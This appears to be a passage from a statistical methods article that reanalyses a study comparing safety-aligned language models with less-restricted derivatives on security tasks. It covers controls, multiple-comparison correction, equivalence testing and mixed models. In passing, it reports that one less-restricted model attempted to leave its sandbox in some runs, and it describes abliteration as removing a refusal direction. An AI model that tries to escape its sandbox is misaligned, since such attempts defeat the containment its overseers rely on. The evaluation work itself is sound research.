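The grounding score agreed more closely with the reviewers' grades, which nearly always fell within one bin of it and had rank correlations with it of 0.60 and 0.65. But the audit covered only Gemma runs, and two language models may miss the same errors.

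If a less-restricted model succeeds more often but also takes more unsafe actions, such as attempts to leave the sandbox, the result is a trade-off rather than a plain improvement. This applies to Gemma 26B, whose less-restricted version took unsafe actions in 5.3% of its runs, while the aligned version took none. The published rates imply eight discordant pairs, all in the same direction, which gives a reconstructed McNemar p-value of 0.0078.

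### Ordinary coding tasks as a control

Condition 4 needs a control, so David and Gervais ran every model pair on two suites of tasks unrelated to security. The sanity suite has 12 small coding tasks, such as finding a wrong branch condition or diagnosing a failed test. The standard coding suite has eight short repair tasks in the style of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of programming problems. They used the same harness as in the security runs and five seeds per task, which gave each model 60 runs on the first suite and 40 on the second.

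The gaps below are the less-restricted model's result minus the aligned model's, worked out from the published figures.

| Model pair | Success gap in points: security | Sanity | Standard coding | Grounding gap: security | Sanity | Standard coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +13.3 | +40.0 | +37.5 | +0.64 | +1.94 | +1.55 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | +10.7 | +51.7 | +25.0 | +2.48 | +3.05 | +1.68 |
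| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.04 | +0.22 | +0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.3 | −1.7 | 0.0 | −2.59 | −2.49 | −1.67 |

The success gap is smallest on the security suite for both Gemma pairs, but it should be largest there if safety training held the aligned models back mainly on security work. The suite includes 12 tasks that neither Gemma model ever solved, which narrow the gap, but the 31B gap is still only 22.2 points without them.

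Percentage-point gaps can be misleading when tasks differ in difficulty, but comparing the odds of success puts the three gaps in the same order. The less-restricted 31B model's odds are about 17 times the aligned model's on security, 49 times on standard coding and 81 times on the sanity suite. These ratios are calculated after adding half a success and half a failure to each model's counts to avoid dividing by zero.

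Both Gemma pairs therefore fail condition 4, as David and Gervais acknowledge. The controls are evidence only against an effect confined to security, so safety training may still have made the aligned models worse at coding in general.

The controls provide little information about success in the other two families, Qwen and Llama, because their pairs together solved the coding tasks in only three of 400 runs.

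### Testing the difference between two gaps

For Gemma 31B, the gap in success is almost three times as large on standard coding as on security tasks. But the task-blocked p-value is 0.25 on coding, compared with 0.0236 on security, because the coding suite has only eight tasks. A reader who looked only at the p-values might report an effect on security and none on coding, and wrongly count condition 4 as met.

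Gelman and Stern described this mistake in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Gelman's earlier blog post, *the difference* (2005), gives an example. One experiment estimates an effect of 25 with a standard error of 10, and another estimates 10 with the same standard error. The first result is significant (p = 0.012) and the second is not. But the difference between the two estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, so it is about one standard error from zero.

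The mistake is common in published research. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that an effect differed by sex. In 111 of them, the researchers tested females and males separately and treated a difference in p-values as a difference between the sexes.

To compare two gaps properly, a researcher can extend the task bootstrap to both suites. Each resample draws 30 security tasks and, separately, eight coding tasks, and the researcher records the difference between the two suites' average gaps. The interval is the middle 95% of these differences.

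The two suites contain different tasks, so their errors are independent and their variances add. For standard coding, the reconstructed results give a standard error of 17.1 points. For security, suppose the less-restricted model solved seven tasks, on 5, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 seeds, and the aligned model solved another task once. This split is invented but fits the published p-value. It gives a standard error of 5.3 points.

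The coding gap is then 24.2 points larger than the security gap, with a standard error of 17.9. A normal approximation gives an interval from −11 to 59 points. The data are compatible with equal gaps and with a security gap up to 11 points larger, but they don't show that the security gap is larger.

The published totals don't show how the sanity suite's 24 successes were spread over its 12 tasks. In the most uneven case, the interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 56 points, just including zero. Combining both coding suites gives a gap of 39.0 points, with an interval that excludes zero even in the most uneven case, where it runs from about 2 to 49 points. That result may only mean the coding tasks are easier, and no one planned the combined test in advance.

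A permutation test is another option. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* shuffled file-size labels among 36 task differences to test whether the effect of a feedback format depended on file size. Shuffling the suite labels among the 38 task gaps in the example above gives a p-value of about 0.08. This test assumes that, under the null hypothesis, the gaps have the same distribution in both suites, including the same spread. The bootstrap does not need that assumption, but it is less reliable with eight tasks.

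### Correcting for several tests

David and Gervais compare four model pairs on two outcomes and three suites, which allows up to 24 tests. With only eight independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. Holm's correction keeps this chance, the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%. It works as follows for m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
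2. Multiply the smallest by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, so that the largest stays as it is.
3. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, raise it to that value. No adjusted value may exceed 1.

If k of the m null hypotheses are true, at most m − k other p-values can come before the smallest p-value for those k hypotheses, so Holm's method multiplies that p-value by at least k. A false alarm is therefore possible only if one of the k p-values is 0.05/k or less, and the chance of that is at most k × 0.05/k, or 5%. This holds even if the tests aren't independent, which matters here because all the models attempted the same tasks.

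The two Gemma McNemar results remain clearly significant after correction for four model pairs. The task-blocked results for success depend much more on which tests the researcher counts as one family. These adjusted values are calculated from the published p-values and, in the last row, from the lower limit of 0.0625 for Qwen and Llama.

| Tests in the family | Gemma 31B, security | Gemma 26B, security |
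|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| The two Gemma security tests | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| The three suites with published task-blocked tests | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| All four model pairs on security | 0.094 | 0.095 |

With three tests, the smallest p-value becomes 3 × 0.0236, or 0.071. The next becomes 2 × 0.0315, or 0.063, and step 3 raises it to 0.071. Neither gap is significant after this correction, but both are if the family contains only the two Gemma security tests. The grounding results are more robust, since both security grounding gaps remain significant even if all six published task-blocked tests form one family. The p-value for the standard coding grounding gap, however, rises to 0.062.

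The case for correcting for multiple comparisons is strongest when any one of several results would have supported the same claim. A researcher who tests four pairs of models, and would report an alignment effect if any pair showed a significant gap, has four chances of a false positive. Chandrahas argues that the correction must also count comparisons the researcher ran but did not report.

The case for exempting a comparison from correction is strongest when the researcher named it in advance as the main test, because its false-alarm rate is then 5% no matter how many secondary tests follow. David and Gervais call Gemma 31B their main matched pair and success their main outcome, which could justify leaving the pair's p-value of 0.0236 for success uncorrected. But they do not specify in their plan whether McNemar's test or the task-blocked test is decisive, and they mention no correction.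 *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* is more explicit, applying Holm's method within families of related tests and treating the remaining comparisons as descriptive.

A claim that requires several tests to all succeed doesn't need a correction for multiple comparisons either, because each added test makes a false claim less likely. This applies to any single model pair, which must meet all four conditions. A correction is needed if the researcher would accept the claim when any one of the four pairs meets them.

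Some researchers avoid the problem by not declaring any result significant. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) reports effect sizes from Bayesian models and doesn't adjust for multiple comparisons because it draws no yes-or-no conclusions. This is reasonable as long as readers don't pick out the largest of many estimates and treat it as the only one.

Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models on MMLU shows how Holm's method behaves in a large family. The three gaps between neighbouring models that were not significant were 0.8 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o), 1.0 point (Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B) and 1.3 points (GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B). Step 3 gives all three the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. Their uncorrected p-values are between about 0.02 and 0.03 under a normal approximation, so all three would have counted as significant without a correction.

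The number of comparisons hardly matters for these gaps because they have the three largest p-values of the 36. Holm's method multiplies those p-values by 3, 2 and 1, and would do the same in a family of only the eight neighbouring gaps. Chandrahas had only each model's overall accuracy, so he used an unpaired test. If the models tend to find the same questions hard, a paired test on their answers to each question would probably find more of the gaps significant.

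Correcting for multiple comparisons can also rule out significance before anyone collects data. The benchmark has five classes of security task with six tasks each, so the smallest possible task-blocked p-value for one class is 0.031. Correcting for five classes raises that minimum to at least 0.156, so no result from this benchmark could establish at the task level that alignment matters for a single class, such as report writing.

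### What else could have caused the gap

The less-restricted models differ from their aligned counterparts in more than how readily they refuse. Abliteration typically removes a direction in a model's internal activations associated with refusal, which also affects anything else the model represents along that direction. Fine-tuning, a changed chat template or different quantization can also alter behaviour. For Gemma 26B, the two quantized files came from different distributors.

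Quantization alone can change which of two similar models scores higher. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied two quantization methods to the same models, using several random samples of the text that guides the compression. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample changed which method scored higher. Those gaps were small, so quantization is a more plausible explanation for Qwen's 3.3-point gap than for Gemma 31B's 13.3-point gap.

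Llama gives the clearest evidence of side effects. Its less-restricted version had 124 tool failures in 150 runs, and a model that cannot operate the tools cannot be used to measure how refusal affects security work. The Gemma derivatives, by contrast, may be better than their parents at operating the tools. On the ten-task subset with the strict harness, the aligned 31B model had a tool failure in all 50 runs, while the less-restricted one had a failure in only one run.

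| Harness | Aligned: mean grounding | Less-restricted: mean grounding | Grounding gap | Success gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.20 | 3.84 | +3.64 | +10 |
| Forgiving | 3.36 | 4.42 | +1.06 | +20 |

The same aligned model's grounding score fell from 3.36 with the forgiving harness to 0.20 with the strict one. The grounding gap was more than three times as large with the strict harness, mostly because of the aligned model's tool failures. The forgiving harness removed those failures but may not have removed all other such disadvantages. David and Gervais compared the harnesses only for Gemma 31B, so nobody knows how much of the 26B model's 2.48-point grounding gap comes from the format of its commands.

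Scoring rules can have equally large effects. In a small test of one model, Singh changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from each response to a GSM8K problem. Measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same responses.

If caution were causing the aligned 31B model's failures, telling it that the work was authorized might have helped. David and Gervais tried three more wordings of the authorization prompt on the ten-task subset, and the model failed all 50 runs with each. This makes it less likely that the model was withholding work it could do. Training could still have weakened the ability itself, which no prompt would restore.

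Grounding scores and success rates partly measure the same thing, so the higher grounding scores don't necessarily explain the higher success rates. In vulnerability localization, for example, naming the right file, function and defect is necessary for success and also earns grounding points. Significant gaps in both are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

The overlap can explain only part of the grounding gap. If every successful Gemma 31B run earned the full five points, the failed runs would still average 3.73 for the less-restricted model and 3.26 for the aligned one (calculated from the published means). Most of the 0.64-point gap therefore remains among the failed runs.

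### When a gap is not significant

Condition 4 requires the less-restricted model to have no comparable advantage on coding. A non-significant coding gap cannot establish that, because almost any gap would be non-significant if the control suite were small enough. *Interaction effect*, a methods article, warns against assuming that a control group shows no effect just because its p-value is above 0.05.

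In an equivalence test, the researcher first sets a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least that large in either direction, rather than that it is zero. Two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level, check whether the gap is above the lower margin and below the upper one. If both are significant, the researcher can claim equivalence within the margin. This happens when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between the two margins.

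Singh gives a formula for the number of pairs needed for 80% power if the true gap is zero:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²,

where d is the proportion of discordant pairs and m is the margin. If the true gap is not zero, the test needs more. The reconstructed Qwen table has nine discordant pairs in 150, so d is 0.06. A margin of two points would then need 928 pairs, about six times as many as the study has.

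Qwen's observed gap of −3.3 points has a 90% interval from about −6.6 to −0.1 points if we treat the pairs as independent. That interval fits within a margin of ±7 points but not ±5, so the published McNemar p-value of 0.18 does not show that the two Qwen models are equally good, even to within five points.

For a claim about coding tasks in general, the unit should again be the task, so the researcher replaces d in the formula with the variance of the task gaps. In the invented Gemma 31B security split, those gaps have a standard deviation of about 29 points. If the gaps varied as much here, a margin of ten points would require about 50 tasks and a margin of five points about 210, compared with the 20 tasks in the two control suites combined.

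A difference can also be statistically significant but small enough for the two results to count as equivalent. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, tested whether each model's accuracy in the two languages was equivalent within a ten-point margin. On 900 matched puzzles, four models' accuracy differed significantly by McNemar's test, but by no more than 4.8 points, and all 12 models in the analysis passed the equivalence test. The margin has to suit the application. Ten points would be far too wide for the security agents, whose highest success rate is 14%.

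Models with equal total scores can also differ on many individual questions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals from public records. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they answered different questions correctly. Singh also audited 16 published claims of equivalence and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

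Equivalence is almost meaningless when both models have very low success rates. Both Qwen models failed every sanity run, so they were equal only in that neither could do the tasks. There were no discordant pairs, and Singh's formula would therefore give a required sample size of zero.

### What mixed-effects models could add

A mixed-effects model could estimate the security gap, the coding gap and the difference between them in a single analysis of all the runs. For one model pair, it might take this form:

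log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + uᵢ + (β₁ + vᵢ)L + β₂C + β₃LC.

Here p is the probability that a run of task i succeeds. L is 1 for the less-restricted model and 0 for the aligned one, and C is 1 for a coding task and 0 for a security task. The term uᵢ allows some tasks to be harder than others, and vᵢ allows the less-restricted model's advantage to vary from task to task. β₃ measures how much that advantage differs between coding and security. If alignment has an effect specific to security tasks, β₁ should be positive and β₃ negative.

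Without vᵢ, the analysis would wrongly treat five seeds of one task as nearly independent evidence about the models. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* includes this term in every fit for that reason, but bases its conclusions on task-level permutation tests because its data did not satisfy the mixed models' assumptions about errors.

Mixed models also allow partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the overall average. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used partial pooling to estimate how a language model's help affected performance on five laboratory tasks, and included a term for each participant's skill. With pooling, the estimate for a task with few successes also uses data from the other tasks.

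Success rates near zero cause problems because the statistical model uses log-odds, which approach minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. The aligned Gemma 26B failed all 150 security runs. If its log-odds of success were −5, the probability of 150 independent failures would be 37%. At −7 it would be 87%, and at −9 it would be 98%. The fit keeps improving as the log-odds fall, so neither the aligned model's success rate nor the gap has a finite best estimate on the log-odds scale.

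A Bayesian analysis can produce a finite answer by adding a prior, which is an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are plausible. But if a model never succeeds, the answer depends heavily on that prior. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), ten of the 13 model checkpoints had no team successes. The paper notes that the data could not identify their odds ratios, and it uses its mixed model only as a sensitivity analysis. David and Gervais had similar reasons for leaving such statistical models to later work. Grounding scores would be easier to model because few of them are zero, except those of the less-restricted Llama.

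With more varied data, mixed-effects models can separate a language model's contribution from that of its harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used this approach on 22 agent benchmarks to estimate reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would stay the same under new conditions. Reliability was at least 0.935 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for the models themselves. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the models' reliability by at most about 0.10, because the benchmarks covered too few harnesses. The same limit applies to David and Gervais's main runs, which all used one harness.

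A general claim about removing alignment would also have to treat the model pairs as a sample, and there are only four. Their security gaps average +4.3 points, with a 95% interval from about −10 to +19 (calculated from the published rates with a t-distribution). This interval is probably too narrow, because the same person made both Gemma derivatives.
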